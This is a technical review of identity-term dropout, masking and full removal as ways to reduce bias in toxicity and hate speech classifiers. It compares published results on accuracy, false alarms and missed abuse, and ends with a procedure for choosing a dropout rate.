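The bias score is hard to interpret. The paper's aim is to lower the toxicity scores of harmless comments that contain identity terms, but it reports no false positive rates for such comments. A GMB-AUC can also rise because the network ranks real abuse higher. On the Smetanin benchmark, the basic network has a GMB-AUC of 0.54, close to random ranking, but an F1 of 0.80. The paper doesn't define the subgroups used to compute the score or report whether the team trained a new network for each benchmark, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

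The problem is worse if the subgroups follow the classes of the word list, because one class is threats and another includes "admin" and "mother". Part of the GMB-AUC would then measure how well the network classifies comments that mention no social group. Because the list is loose, it is also unclear which hidden words changed the scores.

Zueva and colleagues tried only one dropout rate. A lower rate might have avoided the loss of F1, and a higher one might have reduced bias further. An effect that grew steadily with the rate would also have been good evidence that dropout caused it. They reported no control in which other words were hidden at random, so some of the gains could come from word dropout in general. The paper also gives results for a convolutional network, but none with identity dropout. The team expected better results from a pre-trained network like BERT and left that test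 for later.

### Masking group names in BERT

Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, masked the names of targeted communities while fine-tuning BERT on the HateXplain posts. They mention no random draw, so they presumably masked every name in training (a dropout rate of 1) and left the names visible in testing. They trained BERT to label each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and to focus its attention on the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. A weight, λ, set the importance of the second goal.

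| λ | Names masked in training | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 0.689 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 |
| 100 | Yes | 0.694 | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.803 |
| 1 | No | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.799 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.788 |

Most of these figures were worse with masking, although Mehra and colleagues claim in their summary that it reduced bias. The BPSN AUC, which falls when the classifier scores harmless posts about a group above real abuse of others, was lower with masking at both values of λ. Only the BNSP AUC at λ = 100 improved. Mehra and colleagues also counted errors by community and found fewer with masking for posts about Africans and women, but not for posts about Jewish people. They report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

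They offer a good explanation for the worse scores. A post that says something is extremely irritating and demands that people get rid of it is hateful if the hidden word is "Muslims" and harmless if it is "mosquitoes". When the identity term is masked, BERT learns to associate the rest of the sentence with abuse.

Panda and colleagues also tried a more selective form of random masking on the Wikipedia comments. They always masked the identity terms, and they randomly masked words associated with the identity mentioned in each comment. Words with stronger associations were more likely to be masked. The average false positive rate fell from 7.3% to 5.0% on template sentences. On real comments it fell only from 3.6% to 3.4%, which was no better than masking the identity terms alone. That drop was also within the variation between their five training runs.

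### Tying the hidden and visible versions together

Wadhwa and colleagues hid identity terms at random too, but they changed the training goal as well. For each text x, they made copies $x_b$ with some terms replaced by placeholders and minimized

$$\sum_x C(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x_b}\left|g(x)-g(x_b)\right|$$

where C is the usual loss and g is the network's score before its conversion to a probability. The second sum is a penalty for scoring a text and its masked copy differently, which identity dropout lacks.

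Wadhwa and colleagues trained convolutional networks on two datasets, one of toxic comments from a Kaggle competition and one of posts from a white supremacist forum. The table compares ordinary training with training that adds only this penalty, at λ = 1.

| | Kaggle, ordinary | Kaggle, penalty | Forum, ordinary | Forum, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF gap | 0.0084 | 0.0021 | 0.0671 | 0.0203 |
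| AUC | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| Accuracy on toxic texts | 82.7% | 81.2% | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on harmless texts | 92.6% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 69.9% |

The CTF gap fell by about 75% and 70%, while accuracy on toxic texts dropped by one to three percentage points. These effects are much clearer than those of identity dropout in the Russian experiment. But the CTF gap can fall even if harmless texts that mention any identity still score too high. The swaps in the test also came from the same word list as the masked copies.

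### Averaging models that each ignore some words

A program can also hide words from whole models rather than from single readings of a text. *LIMEOUT* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020) introduced such a method, based on dropout, for tables of personal data. *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* (Alves, Amblard and colleagues, 2021) applied a later version, FixOut, to text. For n sensitive words, FixOut trains n models that each ignore a different word and one more that ignores all of them, then averages the n + 1 scores. A model never receives the words it ignores, in training or in use.

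Each sensitive word is missing from two models, the one that ignores only that word and the one that ignores them all. The share of models that ignore it is therefore

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

which is 50% for three words but only 25% for seven. Alves and colleagues restored the share by treating several words as one. They divided eight words into three groups and trained one model without each group and one without all eight. Every word was then missing from two of four models, or 50% again.

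The share of models that ignore a word corresponds to the dropout rate, but it affects the final score more directly. Suppose a word adds 0.4 to the toxicity score in every model that receives it. If half the models ignore the word, it adds only 0.2 to the average score, even if no model has learned anything new from the context.

Alves and colleagues tested FixOut on 4,163 tweets labeled offensive and 4,163 labeled not offensive. They used four simple types of classifier, including logistic regression and random forests (collections of decision trees). Six of their eight words were slurs or variant spellings of slurs, and the other two were "black" and "white". They used two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to estimate how much each word contributed to the classifier's decisions. Both methods remove words from a text and measure how the score changes, but they weight the altered texts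 differently.

According to LIME, the contributions of the selected words fell by nearly half in many cases. In logistic regression, for example, "white" fell from 0.178 to 0.096 and "black" from 0.047 to 0.028. Averaging alone would produce about the same drop. Grouping seems to have mattered, as the theory predicts. In the random forests, SHAP ranked "white" about 25th in importance in both the original model and a seven-word ensemble without groups, but 36th in the ensemble with groups.

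In the SHAP rankings, one variant spelling of a slur moved up in all four types of classifier. In the random forest, it rose from 18th to 12th even though its contribution fell from 0.155 to 0.067, because the contributions of words that had ranked above it fell even more. A word's rank is therefore a poor measure of how far a classifier has stopped relying on it.

None of this shows that FixOut flags fewer harmless tweets, because Alves and colleagues measured neither false positive rates for subgroups nor accuracy on the tweets. Bhargava and colleagues did measure accuracy on their tables. When they predicted incomes with logistic regression, accuracy was 82.7% with all the features, 82.0% without sex, race and marital status, and 84.2% with the averaged models. However, averaging often raises accuracy by itself, and they did not test an average of models that each used all the features.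 FixOut must also run every model each time it scores a text, whereas identity dropout produces a single classifier.

### Word dropout for privacy

Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, used word dropout to protect privacy. In their system, a user's device converts a text into a list of numbers and sends it to a server for classification. The device masks some of the words at random and adds noise to the numbers to make it harder for an eavesdropper to infer private facts from them. The method can mask any word, not just identity terms, and does so when the classifier is in use.

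With ε as the limit on how much one word can reveal (lower is more private), masking a share μ of the words tightens the limit to

$$\varepsilon'=\ln\left[(1-\mu)e^{\varepsilon}+\mu\right]$$

For example, at ε = 1 and μ = 0.5, the new limit is 0.62. The table gives the BERT classifiers' accuracy at ε = 1. The first row has noise but no masking, so the differences between the rows come from the masking.

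| Share of words masked | Sentiment of reviews | News topics | Blog topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.4% | 79.4% | 96.4% |
| 30% | 84.9% | 79.2% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 83.5% | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| 80% | 80.7% | 69.6% | 82.9% |

Lyu and colleagues also report that their method made accuracy more equal between some groups, such as younger and older bloggers. They ran these fairness tests without word dropout (μ = 0), so any improvement came from the noise.

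## What full removal costs in accuracy and missed abuse

Full removal hides every listed identity term in both training and use, so the classifier can't detect whether a comment names gay people or straight people. Researchers have tested full removal much more often than identity dropout. In most of their experiments, the classifier flagged fewer harmless texts about social groups but also missed more abuse. The loss ranged from barely measurable to severe.

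These results are for a dropout rate of 1, and halving them doesn't predict the results at 0.5. For an ideal learner, dropout at any rate below 1 doesn't change the score of a comment whose only identity term is visible, so the drawbacks and benefits of removal appear only at a rate of 1. Real networks may change more gradually, but no published experiment seems to have measured how.

### One shared token for all groups

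Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and averaged ten runs of each version. They tested blindness, which replaced 35 listed words with one token, and two methods that leave the words visible. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with a different identity term and the same label. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty of the same form as Wadhwa and colleagues', but compares each comment with a copy whose identity terms are randomly swapped for others instead of masked. A larger penalty weight λ pushes the network harder to give both versions the same score.

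The table first gives CTF gaps for harmless comments with listed terms, harmless comments with unlisted terms, and toxic comments with listed terms. It then gives the gaps between identities in true negative and true positive rates. Smaller gaps are better, except perhaps the CTF gap for toxic comments, where swapping identity terms should sometimes change the score.

| Method | Harmless, listed | Harmless, unlisted | Toxic, listed | TNR gap | TPR gap |
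|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Logit pairing on harmless comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.029 | – | – |

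Blindness has a CTF gap of zero on listed words by design. It also more than halved the TNR gap, so harmless comments about different groups had more similar chances of being classified as harmless. But the TPR gap grew from 0.082 to 0.114, so the chance of catching abuse depended more on which group the comment named. Strong logit pairing had almost the same effect. Weak logit pairing (λ = 0.05) improved both gaps slightly and halved the CTF gap.

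The overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but comments that mention an identity are too few to change it much. On comments with listed identity terms, the methods that reduced the CTF gap correctly classified more of the harmless comments and fewer of the toxic ones.

Garg and colleagues compared the λ = 5 model with an ordinarily trained classifier on toxic comments that contained identity terms. The λ = 5 model missed 83 that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that another identity term would have made the comment harmless. A classifier that ignores identity can hardly avoid missing such comments. The other 56 misses are harder to excuse, since the toxicity of those comments didn't depend on which group they named.

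The biggest difference between blindness and logit pairing is the toxicity score that identity terms end up with. Blindness's shared token scored 0.54 by itself, whereas a single identity term averaged 0.12 under logit pairing with λ = 5. Blindness lowered the score of "Some people are gay" from 0.98 to 0.61 but raised "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.61, so a website with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag both. Logit pairing gave both 0.14. This is probably because the shared token takes on the average toxicity of all comments containing a listed word, and "gay", which is often used as an insult, weighs heavily in that average. Logit pairing draws replacement terms at random from the list, so it mostly compares a comment about gay people with versions naming groups whose names are rarely used as insults.

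Garg and colleagues left the identity terms visible and applied one version of the penalty only to harmless comments, so that scores for toxic comments could still depend on the group mentioned. The model's CTF gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029 anyway, because the penalty had made the embeddings of the identity terms nearly interchangeable and the network uses the same embeddings for every comment.

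### Terms that are not on the list

Blindness barely changed the CTF gap for words that Garg and colleagues had left off the list, which was 0.090 compared with 0.091 in ordinary training. Equal scores on listed terms can therefore mislead. "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 because "Christian" was off the list, while the same sentence about Jewish, Muslim, gay or straight people scored 0.61. Logit pairing generalized slightly better to unlisted words, with a gap of 0.076 at best.

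Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, four students at Carleton College, repeated the experiment with forum comments as test data in *Replication of “Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness”*. They also found no benefit from blindness on unlisted terms, where the gap was 0.179, against 0.175 with ordinary training. Augmentation reduced the gap to 0.126, and logit pairing with λ = 5 reduced it to 0.035. The last figure overstates the improvement, because the model rated most comments non-toxic and so gave nearly all of them similar low scores. The students conclude that logit pairing can lose far more true positives than the original experiment suggested.

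Removing some terms could even increase the classifier's reliance on others. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) prove that this can happen in linear models with more features than training examples. In one example, two misleading features each have a weight of 2/3. When they remove one, the weight of the other rises to 1, because that feature alone now has to account for the training data. The unchanged gap under blindness suggests that this effect was small for Garg and colleagues' unlisted terms, but a developer can check for it only by testing words that the list omits.

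### Deleting group names from hate speech data

Kennedy and colleagues deleted 25 group words from Gab posts instead of replacing them. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts and tested it on another 1,586, of which 372 were hateful. They also collected 12,500 New York Times articles that mention these words. Apart from quotations, the articles should contain no hate speech, so almost every article a classifier flags is a false alarm.

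They compared deletion with a penalty on the words' importance. With s(x) as the network's raw score for hate, the importance of a word w is the average drop in the score when the program masks it:

$$\phi(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\right],\qquad L=L'+\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w)^2$$

L′ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers the listed words in a post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The main version, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), uses a language model to vary the words around w and averages w's contribution over these contexts. The penalty therefore mainly affects what a word contributes regardless of context, and the network can still learn that "Muslim" matters in a particular hateful sentence. The simpler version, input occlusion (OC), masks the word only in the original post, so it also penalizes what the word contributes in that context.

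The table gives the Gab results averaged over ten runs. The last column is calculated from mean precision and recall, so its figures are approximate.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on news | Harmless Gab posts flagged (of 1,214) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9% | 66.8% | 67.9 | 77.8% | 107 |
| Deletion | 67.6% | 60.1% | 63.4 | 89.8% | 107 |
| OC, α = 0.1 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 64.1 | 89.4% | 169 |
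| SOC, α = 0.1 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 69.5 | 83.2% | 109 |
| SOC, α = 1 | 64.3% | 69.4% | 66.7 | 90.1% | 143 |

Deletion cut false alarms on the news articles from 22% to 10%. It also cut recall from 66.8% to 60.1%, so the network missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts. Recall varied a lot between runs, so the 95% margin of error for this loss is about six percentage points either way. On Gab itself, as the last column shows, deletion caught less hate speech without flagging fewer harmless posts. It reduced false alarms only on news text, which is very different from the posts the network had trained on.

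The strong SOC penalty did as well as deletion on news and caught more hate, but it flagged about 36 more harmless Gab posts. The weak penalty left false alarms on Gab about the same and improved recall slightly, but it achieved a little under half of the gain on news. A pass through the training data took 5 minutes with ordinary BERT and nearly 20 with the SOC penalty.

Deleting ten group words hardly changed the results for BERT trained on Stormfront posts. F1 fell from 55.4 to 54.6, and accuracy on news rose from 92.3% to 92.5%. There was little bias to remove, since BERT already classified nearly all the news articles correctly. For a linear classifier trained on the same posts, accuracy on news rose from 66.8% to 81.3%, and F1 fell from 45.2 to 43.9.

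In another test, Kennedy and colleagues deleted random selections of 0 to 25 words and retrained a linear classifier on the Gab posts, with five selections of each size. As they deleted more words, false alarms on news became rarer and hate detection got worse. They removed each selected word from every text and left the others in place, whereas identity dropout hides every listed word some of the time. The test therefore didn't compare different dropout rates.

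Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the BERT experiments with the original code. On Gab, deletion raised accuracy on news from 70.5% to 84.4%, and recall fell only from 57.7% to 56.0%. Precision fell more, from 64.9% to 59.8%. The gain on news therefore seems reliable, but it is less certain whether deletion mainly harms recall or precision. Purohit and colleagues state that they could not confirm the SOC penalty's advantage in recall on Gab. In their figures, however, recall was 66.2% with the penalty and 56.0% with deletion, a larger difference than in the original. They failed to reproduce the level of the scores, which was lower for both methods.

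Deletion can also affect how well a classifier transfers to another website. When Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on Gab and tested it on Stormfront, deletion lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.1. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, F1 rose from 53.8 to 55.3, well within the variation between runs. *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) tested transfer on data from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. Two annotators went through the 200 word pieces most associated with hate and separated neutral group names like "Muslims" from slurs. Masking the neutral names reduced false alarms on posts that mention identities, including on platforms the classifier had not trained on, but made hate detection on those platforms less reliable.

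### A larger loss on Wikipedia comments

The highest reported cost comes from Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. Like Garg and colleagues, they trained a convolutional network on Wikipedia comments and replaced all identity terms with one token. They compared this with a penalty on the share of the toxicity score that Integrated Gradients assigns to each identity term:

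$$L=L'+\lambda\sum_{i\in I}a_i^2$$

where I is the set of identity terms in the comment and $a_i$ is the share assigned to term i. Two further versions gave comments with identity terms ten times the usual weight, or trained an ordinary classifier first and added the penalty for a few final passes. False alarms and missed abuse in the table are shares of all comments with an identity term.

| Method | F1, all comments | F1, identity comments | False alarms | Missed abuse | AUC, templates |
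|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.692 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 0.885 |
| One shared token | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.8% | 8.1% | 0.930 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 0.952 |
| Penalty added at the end | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.925 |
| More weight on identity comments | 0.739 | 0.704 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 0.850 |

In 1,000 comments with an identity term, a classifier using the shared token would raise about 3 fewer false alarms and miss about 24 more toxic comments. Results were much better on the template sentences, where the differences in error rates between identities fell to zero and the AUC rose. Those sentences express toxicity through words like "hate" or "disgusting", so a classifier can label them without information about which group they mention. A developer who tested only on templates would not notice the missed abuse.

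Liu and Avci's suggestion that the token removes information the network needs can't be the whole explanation. False alarms rose from 1.0% to 1.4% across all comments but fell among comments with identity terms, so they must have risen among comments without any, which the replacement leaves unchanged. The overall AUC also dropped from 0.948 to 0.904, whereas Garg and colleagues saw no drop with a very similar method. Some other difference in training may have contributed, so the size of this loss is doubtful, although its direction agrees with other results.

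The attribution penalty avoided most of the drawbacks of full removal. It lowered the score for "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141 and raised the score for "I am straight" from 0.085 to 0.144. Liu and Avci admit that it also makes the classifier ignore identity terms used as insults. Training took 30 minutes instead of one, or 6 minutes with a coarser calculation of the attributions.

Full removal can lower accuracy even when the identity term adds nothing to what the other words reveal. Khani and Liang show this with a target y that depends on two features, $y=2z_1+2z_2$, and a third feature, $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, that represents the identity term. The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so it contains no information about the effect of $z_2$. Without s, the model with the smallest weights is $2z_1$, which ignores $z_2$. With s, it is $z_1+s$, which equals $2z_1+\alpha z_2$. If α is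 2, this model equals y, so removing s makes it worse, but if α is −2, removing s improves it. The identity term can thus stand in for a feature whose effect the model has too little training data to learn directly. In an experiment with images of digits, the loss in accuracy from removal shrank as the researchers added training data.

### Whether the classifier should ignore the group

Equal scores for all groups make sense for "Some people are gay", but not for "That's so gay". Garg and colleagues treat such asymmetric counterfactuals as exceptions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, see them as central to hate speech, which often uses a stereotype about one group. A sentence that calls someone a terrorist for being Muslim changes meaning if the writer names another religion. They argue that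 a classifier should give two versions the same score only if the swap preserves the meaning.

To decide this automatically, they used GPT-2, a language model that estimates how probable a text is. Their program applies logit pairing to a swapped version x′ of a text x only if

$$P(x)\le P(x')$$

so it excludes swaps that make the sentence less probable. The idea is that a stereotype is more probable with the group it usually targets. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, checked this on 500 posts in which the original group was the most probable one. Given the post with a blank and four groups to choose from, annotators picked the original 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a harder test, they had to choose which of two swaps better preserved the hateful meaning, and agreed with the program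 in 63% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The filter therefore detects something real but makes many mistakes.

Training with the filter gave mixed results. In the 2020 experiment on Stormfront posts, a recurrent network had an F1 of 53.4 with ordinary training, 50.6 when the researchers masked group names, 46.8 with logit pairing on all swaps of harmless posts, and 49.6 with the filter. In stereotypical sentences, the filtered model's average change in score after a swap fell from 0.50 to 0.04, about the same as with masking (0.05), although the researchers had expected it to keep different scores for different groups. They suggest this happened because stereotypes are not always hateful, but the result also fits what Garg and colleagues saw. Even a penalty on selected comments can make the identity terms interchangeable everywhere.

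The filter did better with BERT. In the 2021 experiment, masking lowered F1 from 73.3 to 71.2 on Gab and from 78.5 to 70.9 on Stormfront, while filtered logit pairing reached 73.3 and 82.0. In 2020 the researchers had wanted a larger change in score on stereotypical sentences, but by 2021 they counted a smaller one as fairer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering can preserve accuracy, but not that the classifier learned to treat groups differently where it should. The masking results also need caution, because swapping groups still changed the masked models' scores, which suggests that the names were visible during testing and therefore not fully removed.

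Many hateful statements, however, are equally hateful about any group, and a classifier that responds to the group can misjudge them. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* audited four language models using 421 templates that carry the same label for each of seven groups. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 22 of the 30 templates where one model missed hate against women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected-group status when the same sentence named another group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Full removal would prevent such differences within a template, but the classifier could then miss the statement for every group.

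*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) offers useful terms for how a classifier depends on identity terms. An identity term has high sufficiency if its presence alone tends to produce a hate label, and high necessity if the label depends on its being there. High sufficiency leads to false alarms, while low necessity in openly hateful sentences means that the classifier relies too much on context. Deleting every identity term eliminates both kinds of dependence, but to catch abuse such as "That's so gay", the label has to depend on the identity term to some extent. Training can also make a classifier depend too much on these terms. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), researchers trained classifiers on texts that people had edited slightly to reverse the label. This tends to strengthen the role of identity terms, and one of the resulting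 hate speech classifiers had the highest false positive rate in their comparison.

### Who bears each kind of error

False alarms mainly silence people who write about their own group or defend it. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) shows that the problem is still large. On texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one whose writer was glad to be gay. Missed abuse harms the people it targets, who may belong to the same group.

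Khani and Liang measured both effects for individual terms. They selected about 11,000 Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity terms, trained a classifier on 500 of them, and replaced the terms with a special token. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the changes were much larger for comments containing "gay". Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on the harmless ones and fell by 40 on the toxic ones. A moderation system using this classifier would let gay people discuss their lives more freely but miss much more of the abuse aimed at them.

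Part of this loss would appear as an improvement on a standard fairness measure. Before the replacement, the share of toxic comments the classifier caught differed by up to 70 percentage points between terms. Afterwards, the largest difference was 28 points, partly because the classifier caught much less of the abuse containing "gay". Some of the missed comments may not matter much, since Khani and Liang think raters labeled certain comments toxic out of bias. Their classifier was also a simple logistic regression on weighted word counts, and with 500 training comments it had little chance to learn other signs of abuse.

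Other methods can have a similar trade-off. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), training on comments with swapped group names made scores more equal across groups for harmless texts but less equal for toxic ones. Treating neutral identity terms equally also doesn't prevent every false alarm. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, most of the differences in false alarms between groups came from slurs that group members had reclaimed. A removal list of neutral identity terms leaves those slurs in the text, and adding them to the list would hide some of the clearest evidence of real abuse.

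## Choosing the dropout rate

No published study appears to have compared several dropout rates for identity terms. Zueva and colleagues report only a rate of 0.5, and Moon and colleagues hid their keywords with the same probability in every experiment. A developer therefore has to find a rate by trial, which takes some care because bias measurements vary a lot between training runs and the groups that matter most tend to have the fewest test comments.

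### Rates in neighboring tasks

Researchers have tuned similar rates for other purposes. *CoSe-Co* (2022) trained a model to generate common-sense knowledge related to a sentence, hiding entities in the sentence with a probability of 0.33, the best value on development data. *An Empirical Study of Contextual Data Augmentation for Japanese Zero Anaphora Resolution* (2020) tried six rates from 0.1 to 1 for hiding words of any kind in Japanese texts, where writers often leave out subjects and objects. A control model trained on twice as much unmasked data did no better than the original model, so the gain came from the masking.

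*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), a paper on finding private information in texts, reports the closest thing to a sweep, replacing organization names with other organization names at rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. F1 stayed within 0.6 points of the result at 0, and the confidence interval for every difference included zero. But at 0.5 the model marked 366 organizations instead of 343, and only 5 of the 23 additional ones were correct. A sweep for identity dropout should therefore record false positives and missed abuse separately, because an overall score can stay almost the same while the errors change.

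None of these studies measured bias against social groups, so their best rates are at most a starting point.

### A selection procedure

A cautious way to choose the rate has five steps:

1. Before training, set the largest acceptable fall in accuracy and in recall (the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches), compared with p = 0.
2. Train classifiers at p = 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with at least five random seeds each.
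3. Average the validation results for each rate and discard the rates that break a limit.
4. Among the rest, choose the rate with the lowest false positive rate in the worst subgroup.
5. Test the chosen classifier and the p = 0 classifier once, on data that played no part in the choice.

The recall limit should apply to toxic comments that mention an identity, since losses on these comments barely change overall recall. At p = 1, the program should hide identity terms when the classifier is in use as well as during training, so that this setting tests full removal. Each classifier also needs its own threshold, for example one chosen so that all classifiers flag the same share of validation comments. Otherwise a dropout rate could look better only because it lowers every score.

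The sweep takes 30 training runs. Zueva and colleagues needed about an hour per run on a single graphics processor, so the sweep would take about 30 hours for a network like theirs.

The final test needs fresh data because chance has usually raised the winning setting's score slightly. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) raises this problem for fairness measures, since a search over settings computes the same measure on the same data many times. Its experiments used additional datasets for tuning. The final test should also include the p = 0 classifier, because dropout is justified only if it improves on that classifier.

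### When reasonable criteria disagree

The numbers in this table are invented. Recall is measured on toxic comments that mention an identity, and the last column gives each dropout rate's distance to an ideal point, explained below.

| p | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate, worst subgroup | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 80.0% | 30% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 79.8% | 31% | 1.00 |
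| 0.25 | 93.9% | 79.2% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 93.7% | 78.2% | 19% | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 93.2% | 77.2% | 15% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 72.0% | 12% | 1.00 |

Suppose the website accepts a loss of up to one point of accuracy and two points of recall. This rules out a rate of 0.75, which loses 2.8 points of recall, and a rate of 1, which exceeds both limits. The procedure then gives 0.5.

*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) compares such constraints with other ways of choosing a model. One is the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on another. In the table, this rules out only p = 0.1, since p = 0 is at least as good in every column, and leaves five rates to choose from.

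Another criterion is the distance to an ideal point, a hypothetical model that combines the best values of all the measures. With R for recall and F for the worst subgroup's false positive rate,

$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{R^*-R}{\Delta_R}\right)^2+\left(\frac{F-F^*}{\Delta_F}\right)^2}$$

where R\* and F\* are the best values in the table (80% and 12%), and the two Δ are the differences between the best and worst values (8 and 19 points). Dividing by them puts both measures on a common scale, as Han, Baldwin and Cohn advise. The smallest distance is at 0.75, so this criterion picks a rate that the constraint rules out.

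Another weakness of the distance is that its scale depends on which rates the developer tried. Without the row for p = 1, the best false positive rate is 15% and the two ranges shrink to 2.8 and 16 points. The distances become 0.58 at p = 0.25, 0.69 at 0.5 and 1.00 at 0.75, so the choice moves from 0.75 to 0.25 although no classifier has changed. A developer who uses this criterion should fix the ideal point and the scales in advance.

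Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, combine the measures in a weighted sum. Leaving out the cost of running the model, they maximize accuracy minus λ times a fairness gap, and describe λ as a policy preference that can't be determined from the data. With the worst subgroup's false positive rate as the gap, the table gives p = 0.25 for λ = 0.02, p = 0.5 for λ = 0.1 and p = 1 for λ = 0.3. The constraint is easier to defend to the people affected, because they can dispute "we accept missing two more toxic comments in a hundred", while few would have an opinion on λ = 0.1.

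Selection criteria also disagree on real data. Han, Baldwin and Cohn applied seven criteria to four debiasing methods for predicting people's occupations from their biographies, and each method came out best under at least one criterion. Choosing by fairness alone, with no limit on accuracy, can select a nearly useless classifier. In their experiment, it selected a model with a perfect fairness score on the test data but an accuracy of 29.8%, compared with about 82% for an ordinary model.

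### How much fairness measures vary between runs

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) reports 45,079 experiments with methods that build fairness into training, but none tested identity dropout. On tables of personal data and on images, fairness measures varied throughout training more between runs than accuracy did. For text, a figure caption reports the same pattern, but the main text reports the opposite.

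In ten trials of ordinary training on Jigsaw's comments, accuracy averaged 68.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The gap in error rates between two gender groups averaged 13.4 points with a standard deviation of 6.5. With that much variation in the gap, a comparison of two dropout rates would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points with three runs each, and about 6 with ten. Each trial used a different split of the data, so a developer who keeps the split fixed should see less variation, but three seeds are probably still too few to distinguish a dropout rate of 0.25 from one of 0.5.

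In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned more than a dozen pre-trained networks to detect toxicity. They found that fairness can vary more than accuracy between random seeds, and that choosing models by accuracy alone gives very uneven fairness.

When training stops also matters. Han, Baldwin and Cohn compare two models from epochs 5 and 9 of the same run. For the occupation "DJ", the epoch 5 model had the higher overall true positive rate but was biased by both gender and country wealth. By epoch 9, the model treated rich and poor countries about equally but was still biased by gender. A program that keeps the epoch with the best validation accuracy may choose between such models without anyone noticing. Han, Chi and colleagues obtained stable fairness measures by stopping only once the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, had fallen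 below 0.00001. In a sweep, every dropout rate should have the same stopping rule, chosen beforehand.

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, propose a more thorough check. It draws a random sample from the data with replacement, splits it into training and validation parts, and trains several models on further random samples of the training part. Repeating this shows how often a setting produces a model that is less fair than required. To rank the settings, they suggest a loss that rises steeply when a model is too unfair and gently when it is fairer than it needs to be. With 20 outer samples, 10 inner ones and six dropout rates, the check takes 1,200 training runs, so it is realistic only for small networks or for comparing the last two candidates.

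### Small subgroups

More training runs don't help if the test set has too few comments about a group. If a classifier flags 10 of 100 harmless comments, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{100}}\approx 0.059$$

or 6 percentage points either way. At 19%, the rate for p = 0.5 in the invented table, it is nearly 8 points. With 100 comments per group, the difference between 23% and 19% would therefore be weak evidence that 0.5 is better than 0.25.

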